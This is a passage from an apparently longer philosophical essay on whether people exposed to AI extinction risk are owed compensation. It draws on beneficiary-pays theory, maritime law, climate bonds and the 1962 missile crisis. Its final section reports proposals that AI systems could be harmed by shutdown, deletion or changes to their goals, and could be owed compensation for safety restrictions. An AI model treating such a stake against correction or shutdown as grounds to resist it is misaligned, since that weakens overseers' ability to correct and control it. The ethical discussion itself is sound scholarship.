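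No leading developer appears to have signed the clause. OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned anything above that to the nonprofit that controlled it. In 2025 it replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the company. That stake could become extremely valuable. But humanity, which was supposed to receive the excess, had no vote on the change, and a promise that a company can revise does little to compensate people for bearing a risk.

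### Paying with what nobody owns

Those responsible couldn't pay in full even if the law required it. Anthropic's market value of $1.75 trillion is about 0.02% of the $8.2 quadrillion estimated earlier for a 10% risk of extinction, and would cover a risk of only one in 47,000. Selling the company would raise far less than its market value, because the buyers would have to hand over everything it earned. Its shareholders also can't normally lose more than they invested. All the world's private wealth would cover only about a sixteenth of the $8.2 quadrillion.

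A successful transition might let the developers pay later, since a single star's energy could cover the whole debt. But they would need a right to the star. Nobody owns the stars now, and it isn't obvious that sending the first probe to one would give the developers that right.

Developers who offered to compensate people with stars might be offering what isn't theirs, like a driver who damages your car and offers to pay for the repairs out of the town's funds. Some of that money is already yours, and the rest belongs to neighbours who had nothing to do with the accident.

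If all living people own the reachable stars equally, giving everyone the same compensation from the common stock leaves each person, including the developers, with what they already had. Other people gain only if the developers give up some of their own shares. Suppose ten million founders, investors, employees and officials bear serious responsibility for the risk. Together they would own about 0.12% of the stars. If they gave up their entire share, everyone else would get roughly 150,000 extra stars each, on the lower estimate of cosmic resources.

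That would be far too generous as payment for a danger that might call for less than a doubling of a person's consumption, yet it is only about a thousandth of the cosmos. Those who imposed the risk may therefore be able to pay the girl in Azerbaijan a fixed sum one day, but they have no large share of the cosmos to give her generation. If people born later also have a claim to the stars, a large share for her generation would come mostly out of what those later people would otherwise have had, even though they endangered nobody.

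## Whether future generations owe those who bore the risk

People born after a successful transition will inherit nearly everything it makes possible. They won't have endangered anyone, but unlike the developers, they will have enough to pay a very large debt. If the developers can't compensate the people they put at risk, perhaps future generations should.

The claim that future generations owe something to those who bore the risk usually rests on the beneficiary-pays principle, which holds that people who gain from a wrong or a sacrifice owe something to those it harmed, even if the beneficiaries did nothing wrong. Philosophers have applied it mainly to colonialism, slavery and climate change, where many of the people responsible are dead.

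### Gaining from someone else's wrong

In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), the political philosopher Daniel Butt imagines four farmers on an island, each of whom needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year to survive. One works all day and harvests 700 kilos, while the other three do just enough to get their 200. Then one of those three secretly tries to divert an underground river to water her own field. She botches it, leaving her field and one neighbour's without water and doubling another neighbour's harvest to 400 kilos. The culprit kills herself, and the ruined neighbour will starve unless somebody gives her 200 kilos. Although the hard worker could spare them most easily, Butt thinks the farmer whose harvest doubled has a special responsibility to help, because she gained from the act that ruined the victim.

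In debates about climate change, the main alternatives to the beneficiary-pays principle are to charge the countries that emitted the most greenhouse gas or those that can best afford to pay. Page (2011), in *Climatic Justice and the Fair Distribution of Atmospheric Burdens*, objects that ability to pay gives no reason why rich countries should pay except that they can. If they became rich by burning coal and oil, the beneficiary-pays principle gives another reason, which is that they benefited from the emissions.

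Butt defends the principle mainly by arguing that it is inconsistent to condemn a wrong and keep what you gained from it. If a bully throws a child's ball over your fence, for example, it would be inconsistent to tell the child that the bully was wrong to do it and then refuse to give the ball back.

It is harder to decide what you owe when you have nothing to hand back. In another of Butt's examples, your neighbour pays a gardener £1,000 to cut her hedge into a peacock. Her enemy switches the instructions, so the gardener cuts your hedge instead. You had wanted exactly this and had written to the same gardener offering £1,000, but forgot to post the letter. In *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, Butt thinks you should give your neighbour the £1,000, but reports that the example sharply divides audiences.

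Other philosophers reject the principle. Robert Huseby's *Should the beneficiaries pay?* (2015) argues that it is implausible, both in general and for climate change. García-Portela's *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice* (2022) holds that the move from charging polluters to charging beneficiaries is unjustified. Some critics think the principle's appeal comes from a different idea, that lucky people should share with unlucky ones. *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* replies that luck can't explain who should receive the money. If a law firm promotes men because it discriminates against women, the men owe something to those women in particular, rather than to unlucky people in general.

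If what people owe depends on luck, people born into a rich future should share with whoever is worst off in their own time, and the survivors of the AI transition have no special claim on them.

Even if the principle is sound, its defenders limit it in ways that make a cosmic debt unlikely. On Butt's account, beneficiaries have to pay only if the wrongdoer can't, and only until the victim is no longer worse off because of the wrong. By the earlier calculations, full compensation for a 10% risk of extinction would be roughly a doubling of consumption, or nothing if a longer life already makes up for the danger. A larger inheritance would make this easier to pay but wouldn't increase the amount owed.

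Barry and Wiens, in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, limit the principle further. In one of their cases, a man retreats to a café to avoid a terrorist's bomb and meets a woman who later becomes his partner in a very profitable business. They have both gained from the bombing, but it seems far-fetched that they owe the injured a share of the profits. Barry and Wiens conclude that an innocent person who benefits from a wrong owes the victim something only if keeping the benefit prolongs the wrong. This happens when the person holds something the victim still has a claim to, or profits from an unfair practice whose victims have had no redress.

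Their test covers rights violations that leave the victim no worse off, so it doesn't exclude the survivors merely because they escaped unhurt. But a woman born in 2200 who owns a star holds nothing taken from the girl in Azerbaijan, unless the girl had a staked share in it. The woman's good fortune resulted partly from a dangerous gamble, much as the two partners' profits resulted partly from a bomb.

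Heirs of people who imposed the risk, however, can owe compensation out of what they inherit. In another case from Barry and Wiens, Bill steals John's car and gives Susan his own old car, which he no longer needs. If Bill disappears, John can claim from Susan up to the value of what he lost, because the theft made the gift possible. Similarly, if the founder of an AI company died owing the girl compensation, his grandchildren should pay her from his fortune before keeping the rest. Courts already make estates pay their debts before the heirs receive anything. But the grandchildren would owe only what the founder owed, and people who inherited nothing from him would owe none of it.

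All these cases start from a wrong. But if the expected benefits of AI were large enough to justify the risk, future people might have gained from something dangerous but permissible. *Compensating beneficiaries* considers bystanders whom soldiers injure during a justified military rescue. The bystanders may still have a claim to compensation, though not necessarily against the soldiers. One could similarly argue that if developers justify the danger of AI by pointing to trillions of future people, those people should help compensate those who faced it. This is a reasonable argument for sharing the burden of an injury. But the survivors of a safe transition have no injury, so they would first have to show that the danger caused them some other loss.

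### Benefits nobody asked for

The title of Butt's paper about the hedge comes from David Hume, who objected when a contractor billed him for repairs made to his house without his consent. Hume argued that if he had to pay, tradesmen could repair any house they liked in Edinburgh and bill the owner. The survivors' claim on later generations has a similar problem, because people born in 2200 will not have consented to the transition.

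The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggested in 1955 how people can owe something for benefits they never asked for. He argued that when people limit their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls developed this into a principle of fair play. Suppose a town agrees to stop watering lawns during a drought so that the reservoir doesn't run dry. If you drink the water your neighbours saved while secretly watering your lawn, you are treating them unfairly.

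Nozick's objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* concerns a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system. Each day a different resident plays records, tells stories and reads the news. After you have enjoyed listening for months, your day comes. Nozick thinks you don't have to give it up, since you never agreed to take part and might have preferred a free day to the year's entertainment. In his view, people can't give others a benefit and then demand something in return. Rawls's version partly avoids the objection by requiring that people have accepted the benefits voluntarily.

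People born in 2200 can't accept or refuse the transition, because it will have been settled long before they are born. The listener in Nozick's public-address example could at least have objected at the first meeting. Some defenders of fair play reply that consent matters less for things almost everyone needs, such as defence against invasion. Freedom from disease and the survival of humanity seem more like defence than like music broadcast by neighbours. So Nozick's objection weakens the claim that future people owe those who bore the risk, but doesn't defeat it.

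A bigger difficulty is that people are owed repayment under fair play for doing their part, and survivors like the girl in Azerbaijan had no part to do. She would have one if countries agreed to delay superintelligence until it was safer, and she gave up several years of better medicine as a result. She and everyone else who waited would then be like the people who let their lawns die. Later generations would have gained from their restraint and could owe them something for it.

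Letting the present generation decide what it should receive also creates a conflict of interest. It would be judging its own claim, and the future generations who would owe it don't yet exist to dispute that claim.

Butt takes a milder view of unrequested services. He imagines Girl Guides who clean up a park and then leave notes asking anyone who feels they benefited to consider a donation. He thinks nobody should have to pay, but that there may be something wrong with a resident who values the clean park and gives nothing. Future people might likewise have good reason to be grateful to those who made the transition safe. Gratitude would let them choose how much to give, unlike a title to part of the cosmos that others claimed before they were born.

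### Owing one's existence to the transition

Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if your parents had conceived a month later, they would almost certainly have had a different child. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit used this fact to raise what he called the non-identity problem. Large events change whom people meet and when they have children, so after a few generations, everyone alive is someone who wouldn't otherwise have existed. Lecture slides from the University of Oxford (2013) apply the problem to historical injustice. If a past wrong had never happened, its victims' descendants would never have lived, so it is hard to explain how the wrong harmed those descendants.

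The problem also makes it hard to explain how later people have gained. Suppose a woman born in 2150 lives in great comfort because of superintelligence. Without superintelligence she would never have existed, so it did not make her richer than she would otherwise have been. Simon Caney has raised this objection against charging people today for the benefits of past industrialisation.

*Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* answers that people can benefit from something without being better off than they would otherwise have been. Some white-owned businesses in South Africa argued that they would have made more money without apartheid. Even if they were right, they still profited from apartheid, and it seems reasonable to ask them to help its victims. On this view, the woman born in 2150 benefits from AI because it gives her health and wealth, whatever would have happened without it.

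If so, her existence may be a benefit too. Parfit thought that causing someone to exist could be good for that person, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. It doesn't follow that she owes anyone for it. The Second World War separated some couples and brought others together, so nearly everyone born since would not exist without it, or without Hitler's decision to invade Poland. Nobody thinks they owe a debt for that. We may owe something to the soldiers who defeated him, but for fighting rather than for changing which people were born.

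Nobody could avoid a debt for existing, whereas Hume could have turned the contractor away if he had been at home. The debt would also have no obvious limit, because someone with a good life might value that life more than everything they own.

*Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* distinguishes a person's existence from the further benefits they enjoy. People who exist and benefit because of a past injustice may find it hard to justify keeping all of those further benefits. Likewise, a woman born in 2150 may owe nothing for being alive but still have to share her wealth, so the non-identity problem doesn't excuse her entirely. Whether she should share it with survivors of the transition, rather than with someone else, depends on what the survivors did to deserve it.

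### The passenger and the rower

A passenger and a rower survive the same storm in a small boat carrying medicine that saves a town. The townspeople would have reason to thank the rower, who helped the boat arrive. They might be glad that the passenger survived, but they would have received the same medicine if he had stayed at home.

Nearly everyone who lives through the AI transition bears its risk without affecting how it turns out. If the girl in Azerbaijan had spent the whole period safely on another planet, superintelligence would have been just as likely to go well, and later people would have inherited the same cosmos. They benefit from the work that made AI powerful and safe, but not from her exposure to the danger, which was a side effect of the transition.

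Exposure to danger is sometimes useful in itself. Doctors testing a malaria vaccine may deliberately infect volunteers, and later patients benefit because the volunteers took that risk. In a few similar cases during the AI transition, an injury caused by an early AI system may reveal a fault that engineers then correct. But being in danger of extinction doesn't teach engineers anything, and if the girl had died along with everyone else, nobody would have been left to learn from it.

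The public as a whole did contribute, because developers could never have gone ahead if billions of people had refused to let them. Perhaps voters in the countries with the leading companies contributed in the same way. But the girl had never heard of AI and couldn't have stopped anyone. Tolerating the danger also helped to keep it going, so it would be strange to reward people for that.

People who reduce the danger have a much better claim on the future. If researchers lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, they give every later generation an additional one-in-100 chance of existing. Citizens without technical expertise might also lower the risk by campaigning for stricter testing. But like an arsonist who puts out part of his own fire, developers who reduce a danger they created can hardly demand a reward.

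The passenger may still have a serious complaint against the boat's owner if the owner dragged him aboard. That complaint doesn't become one against the townspeople when the owner runs out of money.

### What the law of the sea pays for

General average, one of the oldest rules in maritime law, was already part of Roman law. When a captain deliberately sacrifices part of the ship or cargo to save the rest, the rule spreads the loss among all the owners in proportion to what each had at stake.

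Suppose a ship worth $60 million is carrying $25 million of one merchant's goods and $15 million of another's. In a storm, the captain saves the ship by throwing overboard $10 million of the second merchant's goods. The loss is 10% of the $100 million at stake, so each owner bears 10% of what they had. The shipowner pays $6 million and the first merchant pays $2.5 million. The second merchant receives this $8.5 million and bears the remaining $1.5 million.

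The first merchant's goods were in the same storm, but he receives nothing for the danger because the goods arrived safely. General average compensates only for sacrifices, and people who lived through a safe transition without giving anything up are in his position.

People who die during a delay are closer to the second merchant. If the world waited a year to make superintelligence safer, tens of millions of people could lose their only chance of a cure. Later generations would benefit from the lower risk, and under general average, the people who lost most from the delay would have the strongest claim on them. The dead couldn't collect it themselves, but later people could support their families or causes they cared about. The comparison is imperfect, because general average covers only property. Roman lawyers held that nobody could put a price on the body of a free person, so passengers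 didn't have to contribute for being saved.

Salvage law rewards people who voluntarily rescue a ship or its cargo. According to the International Maritime Organization's page *International Convention on Salvage*, a 1910 convention followed the principle of "no cure, no pay", which meant rescuers were paid only if they succeeded. This gave them little reason to tow a leaking tanker away from the coast if they were unlikely to save it. The *1989 International Convention on Salvage* keeps the general principle but lets rescuers recover their expenses, and sometimes more, for trying to protect the environment from a damaged ship.

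The 1989 convention also limits who can claim and how much they can get

- The reward can't exceed the value of the ship and other property saved.
- Rescuers earn nothing for work they already had a contract to do.
- They can lose some or all of the reward if their own fault made the rescue necessary.
- They generally earn nothing if they ignored a reasonable order from the owner or captain to stay away.
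- People whose lives they save don't have to pay, although national law may provide otherwise.

These rules fit people who reduce the risk of extinction far better than people who only bear it. A volunteer who finds a dangerous flaw in an AI system resembles a salvor. An employee whose job is to find such flaws has already agreed to a wage, and a company that built the flawed system may lose its reward because it was at fault. The exemption for people whose lives were saved is also a reason not to charge future people for existing. Under the convention, someone who saves only lives can still get a fair share of what other rescuers earn for saving the property. Similarly, a reward for protecting humanity could come from the resources that its survival makes available.

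The cap would do little to limit a claim on the cosmos, since the property saved would be the cosmos itself. But salvage awards don't necessarily rise in proportion to the value saved. In *The Amérique* (1874), the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for much of the British Empire, reduced an award because the great value of the ship and cargo had made it too large for the service performed. By that standard, even people who made AI safer couldn't claim galaxies merely because so much was at stake.

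### Sending payment back in time

Most people alive today may die before later generations have much to give them. The philosopher John Broome and the economist Duncan Foley address a similar problem with climate change in *A World Climate Bank* (2016). They argue that future people can in effect pay the present generation to reduce its emissions.

They illustrate the idea with two islands. Factories on Windward Island send smog to Leeward Island. The Leeward Islanders would pay for cleaner air, but the wind is so strong that they can't send anything back. However, the Windward Islanders regularly float gifts downwind, so they can reduce the smog and compensate themselves by keeping some of the gifts. The Leeward Islanders then get fewer gifts but cleaner air, and both sides can end up better off.

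The present generation also leaves gifts, such as roads, cities and unused natural resources. Broome and Foley propose that an international bank sell very long-term bonds, perhaps lasting 300 years. Investors would buy the bonds instead of financing ordinary projects, and the bank would use the money to cut emissions and compensate people who lose from the cuts. Future people would inherit fewer roads and a better climate. Broome and Foley acknowledge that this isn't literally borrowing from the future, because the bank would borrow from people alive now, and future taxpayers would repay future bondholders.

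Governments could also use bonds to pay for making AI safer. If delaying AI left people poorer or without medical care, bonds could finance help for them, and the generations that gained from the lower risk would repay the debt. But this would be payment for reducing a danger to the future, just as Broome and Foley's bank would pay people to reduce emissions. Broome and Foley say the present generation has no right to this compensation. They propose it because governments have refused to make sacrifices. To people born later, the present generation includes those who are gambling with the future, so paying it would be partly like paying polluters to stop.

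The method also can't bring future wealth back to 2026, because anything people consume now has to come from what exists now. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, or about $30 trillion a year. Consuming all of that instead would give each person about $3,700 a year, and machines and buildings would soon wear out. The earlier estimate of compensation for a 10% risk, at American values, was $1 million per person. People alive before the transition can't receive anything like that as a group, however rich their descendants become.

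A smaller payment to poorer people is more realistic. Governments could borrow enough to give each of the poorest four billion people $1,000, at a cost of about 3% of one year's world output. Wealthy investors would consume or invest less now in return for repayment after the transition. The girl in Azerbaijan would have her money before the outcome was known. Lenders would demand higher interest because the bonds would go unpaid if AI killed everyone, but later generations might be able to afford it.

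Some of the objections to Broome and Foley's proposal apply here too. Lawlor argues that their promise of a solution without sacrifice depends on doubtful assumptions and could harm both present and future generations. Arrhenius, in a response to *A World Climate Bank*, points out that a fixed amount of resources might leave each future person very little if there are enough people. The non-identity problem also arises, because reducing investment changes who will be born. Broome (2024), in *Writings on Climate Change*, accepts that common notions of efficiency fail when a choice affects who will exist, and says that fixing them makes their lessons less significant in practice.

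People alive now won't need any of this if they live long enough. Broome and Foley note that generations already pay each other through pensions, in which workers support retired people and later receive support from younger people. If the girl in Azerbaijan lives for 1,400 years, people born in 2200 could pay her directly. But she would already have received the transition's most valuable benefit, along with centuries in which to earn and save, so she would have less reason to want payment than people who die too soon to collect it.

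### How much later people could be asked to give

If each star eventually sustains ten billion people, the cosmos could sustain 10²⁸ people at a time, on the lower estimate of its resources. Giving each person now alive one star would take about one in every 120 million stars. A tax at that rate on an annual income of $100,000 would be less than a tenth of a cent. It is hard to imagine anybody reasonably objecting to this.

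Compensating people for a modest risk would take only a tiny fraction of one star's output. The first generations after the transition would be far poorer than those that settle other galaxies, but even they could probably provide that compensation once they were using a little of the Sun's energy.

A low cost makes a payment easier to justify, but it doesn't create a debt. If a stranger with no claim on you demands a penny, you can refuse even though you wouldn't miss it. The survivors would need a reason to be paid, such as a sacrifice they made, a need they have or an unpaid debt that came with an inheritance.

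A percentage would be much harder to defend than a fixed sum. If the people alive at the transition kept 1% of the stars, each would have about 1.2 million of them, and each share could sustain 12 quadrillion people. If they lived very long lives, they could collect rent from everyone born later for more than a thousand years. Governments sometimes charge people in proportion to what they gain, as when drivers pay for roads through fuel taxes. But *The moral force of the benefit principle* reports wide agreement among theorists that this can't be extended into a general principle of fair taxation. Fuel taxes also pay for building and repairing roads, whereas a tax on the stars would pay people for a risk they bore in the past.

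If the survivors took half the cosmos, later generations would have to have half as many people or half as much for each person. They could reasonably refuse to give that much to people who had merely lived through the transition. They would have less reason to refuse a fixed contribution for those who gave something up to make the transition safer, including the families of people who died while the world waited.

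## Whether other generations could make the same claim

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The grandmother of the girl in Azerbaijan might have been a child then, in what was still a Soviet republic. Neither government asked her permission to risk her life, and the crisis passed without harming her. If the girl has a claim to compensation for living through the AI transition, her grandmother seems to have one for living through the missile crisis.

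The risk-bearing argument rests on the rule that anyone who endangers others without their consent owes them compensation. This rule applies in any year, which is a problem for the argument's sixth premise, that the claim belongs especially to people alive at the AI transition. Defenders of the premise have to show that these people bear far more of the risk than anyone else, or that their claim is different in kind.

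### War and extinction in 1962

Officials who lived through the Cuban Missile Crisis disagreed about how dangerous it was. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) collects some of their estimates of the chance of war. Douglas Dillon, one of President Kennedy's advisers, recalled seeing no real risk of a nuclear exchange. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk at one in 100, and Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even. Hellman's own estimate is more than 10%, based partly on facts that Americans learned only later. For example, Soviet submarines under attack from American destroyers carried nuclear torpedoes. The Soviet Union had also sent 100 tactical nuclear weapons to Cuba, and Foreign Affairs' *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50* reports that the local commander could have launched them without further codes from Moscow.

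These are all chances of war, and the chance of extinction was much smaller. In the 2020 interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (80,000 Hours), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at 2%. Multiplying the two gives one in 1,000. If the 2% also applied in 1962, the risk was about 0.7% to 1% using Kennedy's odds, 0.2% using Hellman's 10%, and 0.02% using Bundy's one in 100.

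Even these figures probably overstate the risk of extinction, because Ord's 2% includes a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover. Ord later wrote in *The Precipice Revisited* that nobody knows of a scientific pathway from all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) also think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. In one model they cite, more than 5 billion people die after a war between the United States and Russia, while another group of modellers expects much less soot and a milder outcome. But the arsenals of 1962 were larger, with about 27,000 American and 3,000 Soviet weapons according to Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, compared with roughly 12,500 worldwide today.

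A nuclear war could still have killed many people without causing extinction. *One Step from Nuclear War* (Sherwin, 2012) opens with an imagined history of the war in which more than 200 million North Americans die, nearly the whole population of the United States and Canada at the time. Two to four times as many die in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. If Kennedy's odds were right and the war had gone like this, an American in 1962 had at least a one-in-three chance of being killed, far above the median estimates for AI. The risk was much lower for people in places like New Zealand.

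### Before and after the missile crisis

Every generation has faced some risk of extinction. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes, based on how long humans have already survived. Using the record of the whole genus *Homo*, it puts this risk at probably below one in 870,000 a year, or about one in 12,000 over a 70-year life. Nobody imposed this natural risk, so no one is owed compensation for it. People who lived before 1945 therefore have no such claim, except against anyone who endangered them in some other way.

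Human activity accounts for nearly all the danger in Ord's 2020 estimates, which cover the following hundred years.

| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
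| All causes | 1 in 6 |

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", and suggests the uncertainty may be even greater. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord concluded nuclear risk had risen since he wrote his book, partly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he said AI still posed the most risk, at least for this decade, and the case for worrying about it had become less speculative.

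Other estimates of nuclear risk are much higher. Hellman puts the chance of a major nuclear war in the decades before the invasion at about 1% a year, which would add up to 63% over a century, compared with Ord's 5%. At Hellman's rate, somebody who lived from 1990 to 2022 faced about a 27% chance of such a war. Multiplying that by Ord's 2% gives an existential risk of about one in 180, in a period that most people remember as fairly safe. So the missile crisis was the worst moment of a danger that has lasted since the 1940s.

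### Sharing the claim by expected deaths

Suppose a fund divides cosmic resources among groups in proportion to the deaths expected from the risk each group faced. A 10% risk of extinction from AI for 8.2 billion people amounts to 820 million expected deaths, and a 1% risk for the 3.1 billion people alive in 1962 amounts to 31 million. The people of 1962 would then get about 4% of the total. On the lower estimate of cosmic resources, that is about 12 million stars each, compared with 118 million for each person alive now.

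The 4% depends on generous assumptions about extinction and leaves out deaths from a war that humanity survived. With Hellman's 10% chance of war and Ord's 2%, the 1962 generation's share falls below 1%. With Kennedy's one-in-three chance of war and the lower end of Sherwin's imagined toll, about 600 million, expected deaths come to 200 million and the share rises to a fifth.

Later generations matter much more to the calculation. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that cosmic resources could support about 10³⁵ human lives over the remaining lifetime of the universe. Suppose other people's activities expose each of those people to a one-in-a-trillion chance of death. This risk is tiny. At the upper limit from the record of *Homo*, the natural risk of extinction exceeds one in a trillion in under half a minute.

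| Group | People | Risk to each | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive in 1962 | 3.1 billion | 1% | 31 million |
| Alive at the AI transition | 8.2 billion | 10% | 820 million |
| Born later | 10³⁵ | one in a trillion | 10²³ |

People alive at the transition would now get less than a hundred-trillionth of the total. On the lower estimate, this is about 8,200 stars, or one for every million people. A millionth of a star like the Sun still gives off about 19 million times as much energy as all of humanity uses today, so the girl in Azerbaijan would still be very well off. But her generation would no longer have a large share of the cosmos. Doubting that the future will be so big barely changes this. Even if there is only a one-in-a-million chance of 10³⁵ later lives, their expected deaths outnumber the present generation's by more than 100 million to one.

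### Whether tiny risks should count

Many people will suspect a mistake when one-in-a-trillion risks together outweigh a one-in-ten risk. Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025) defends a version of this suspicion. In her example, a philanthropist can either save ten patients who will otherwise die, or fund AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of death for 100 million people. Curran thinks the philanthropist should save the patients, even though the research would save 50 lives in expectation.

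Curran's reason is that a small burden shouldn't compete with a large one if it would be wrong to avoid the small one by leaving someone else to bear the large one. Suppose a child is choking on the other side of a road, and a man refuses to cross because there is a very small chance a car will hit him. Most people would think he acts wrongly, so his tiny risk doesn't count against the child's large one. In her view, adding up many such risks doesn't change this, because no one person bears the total. Francis (2024) disagrees, arguing in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* that small risks to many people should sometimes take priority.

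Curran also objects to relying on expected deaths when everyone shares the same fate. If the philanthropist ignores the research, either 100 million people will die or nobody will, and there is no outcome in which the research would have saved 50. This is a good point, but it weakens the present generation's claim more than those of later generations. Extinction from AI would kill all 8.2 billion people, so no outcome has 820 million deaths. The risks to people spread across many galaxies and billions of years would be largely independent, because a disaster near one star could hardly reach the others. If so, about 10²³ of those people would actually die.

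Choosing whom to rescue also differs from dividing resources, because the philanthropist can't help both groups, whereas a fund can pay everyone something. When a bank fails and some customers lose their life savings, the liquidator doesn't ignore those with small balances, even if the small balances make up most of what the bank owes.

Suppose the fund nevertheless excludes anyone whose risk was below one in a million. The people of 1962 would still qualify, and so might a great many later people. If one in every 10²⁰ of the 10³⁵ later lives involved a 10% risk, that would be 10¹⁵ people and 10¹⁴ expected deaths, over 100,000 times the present generation's total. A rule that allocates shares in proportion to risk therefore gives the girl a larger share than almost anyone born later, but it doesn't reserve most of the cosmos for her generation.

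### What might set this generation apart

Defenders of the sixth premise could say that people alive now face an unusually large risk per person. At 10%, it is ten times the highest estimate of extinction risk in 1962. But other groups have faced worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. The survivors had faced a far greater danger than the one from AI, and instead of being compensated, they lost much of their land. A larger risk is a reason to give each person a larger share, but it doesn't cancel the claims of people who faced a smaller one.

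A better reason is that if AI opens up other galaxies, people alive at the transition will have been put at risk by the same project that made this possible. The Cuban missile crisis put people at risk without making other galaxies any easier to reach. On this view, the grandmother may have a claim against the governments that endangered her, but she has no claim to a share of the galaxies that AI opens up.

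This separates the AI transition from 1962, but it matters only if endangering people entitles them to a share of the gains. If people are owed compensation for the risk itself, the grandmother has the same kind of claim as the girl. The connection between the risk and the gains also doesn't exclude people born later. Someone living near an early launch site for interstellar probes, or travelling to another star on an untested ship, might face a danger tied even more closely to the use of cosmic resources.

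### Being alive to collect

Most of the people alive in 1962 are now dead, which is the most obvious difference between them and the girl. Roughly 900 million of the 3.1 billion are still alive, and they have claims for both the risk they bore then and the risk they bear now. If the grandmother's risk was 1% in 1962 and is 10% now, shares strictly proportional to risk would give her about a tenth more than her granddaughter.

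A creditor's death doesn't usually cancel a debt. If a bank owes a customer money and the customer dies, the bank has to pay the heirs. Otherwise, debtors could profit by delaying until their creditors died. If the two governments owed the people of 1962 compensation, those people's deaths shouldn't cancel it either.

Whether it matters morally that a claimant is alive depends on what compensation is for. If it is meant to improve people's lives, paying the dead is pointless, which is a reason to pay only the living. If it is redress for violating someone's rights, the victim's death does not undo the violation, and heirs could collect. Survivors of the AI transition can't easily reject this second view, because unless they had been promised payment before the danger passed, they too would be asking for late payment of an old debt.

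The dead may have interests that outlast them. Many parents in 1962 cared more about their children's survival than about money, and people often want promises made to them to be kept after they die. The best way to honour such wishes might be to look after their descendants or the places they loved. If the dead are owed anything, they are also owed an honest account of how close the American and Soviet governments came to war.

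Paying the heirs would change little about who gets money. Everyone born since 1962 descends from somebody who was alive then, so the heirs already have claims of their own. The main effect would be to give more to people with few siblings and cousins. People who were alive in 1962 and have since died would account for less than 3% of the two generations' combined claims, which hardly seems worth the trouble of tracing billions of family trees. This is a good practical reason to leave them out, but it doesn't give the living a greater right to the cosmos.

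### A day too early and a day too late

The same problem arises within the present generation. Suppose the AI transition lasts ten years and its 10% risk of extinction is spread evenly over them. A baby born the day before the transition ends bears a risk of about one in 35,000. A man who dies that same day, after living through the rest of the transition, has borne almost all of the 10%. If everyone alive at the end gets an equal share, the baby receives over a hundred million stars and the man receives none.

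Dividing the stars in proportion to risk would give the baby about 35,000 and the man's heirs nearly a full share. At present rates, more than 600 million people would die in those ten years, so leaving them out is a large omission.

The answer changes if the danger is concentrated in one moment, such as the launch of a single system. A baby born the day before the launch bears the full 10% risk, while a man who dies that day bears none. Bostrom and colleagues' phrase "alive at the time when the dangerous transition occurs" is easiest to apply here. In a longer transition, somebody has to choose a date, and if twins were born on either side of midnight, one could receive a hundred million stars and the other nothing.

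It may also be impossible to tell when the danger ended. Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the moment when people can no longer prevent it, which may come long before anyone dies. A good outcome could likewise become certain years before people realise they are safe. Babies born in between would have faced no danger, although their parents had good reason to fear for them.

Monthly payments during the transition would avoid most of these difficulties. The newborn would get one payment, and the dying man would already have received all of his. People could adjust the amount as estimates of the danger changed, and nobody would have to agree on a final date. But the payments would have to come out of present wealth, so they would be small.

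### AI systems as claimants

Some of those present at the transition may not be human. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that some AI systems could have interests that matter morally, though they say it isn't obvious whether present or near-term systems are conscious. If a system has such interests, shutting it down, deleting it or changing its goals could harm it.

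An AI system wouldn't necessarily share the risk of extinction, since in the scenario people fear most, the AI outlives humanity. The danger to it comes mostly from people protecting themselves, as when a company deletes a system that behaves suspiciously. If exposing someone to danger for other people's benefit calls for compensation, a system with interests could have a very strong claim, because its chance of being deleted may be close to 100%. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that misaligned systems may deserve compensation for restrictions that protect the public, and well-behaved ones for the great benefits they bring.

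They also propose that developers store copies of early systems and compensate them once it is safe to do so. A stored system would therefore be easier to compensate than a person who died in 1962. Storage might also reduce what the system is owed, since switching off a system that someone will later restart is more like putting it to sleep than killing it. Deciding what would benefit the restored system is harder. *Comment on Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* objects that the proposal confuses the standard developers used to select a system with what the system values. Giving it more of the reward it got in training might be as useless to it as a medal for having many descendants would be to most people.

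Consent is no easier to judge. Bostrom and Shulman think that a system capable of informed consent shouldn't be made to work without it, but they warn that developers could engineer that consent. An engineer who gladly joins an AI company may give up a claim to compensation, but it isn't clear that a system trained to accept deletion cheerfully has given up its claim.

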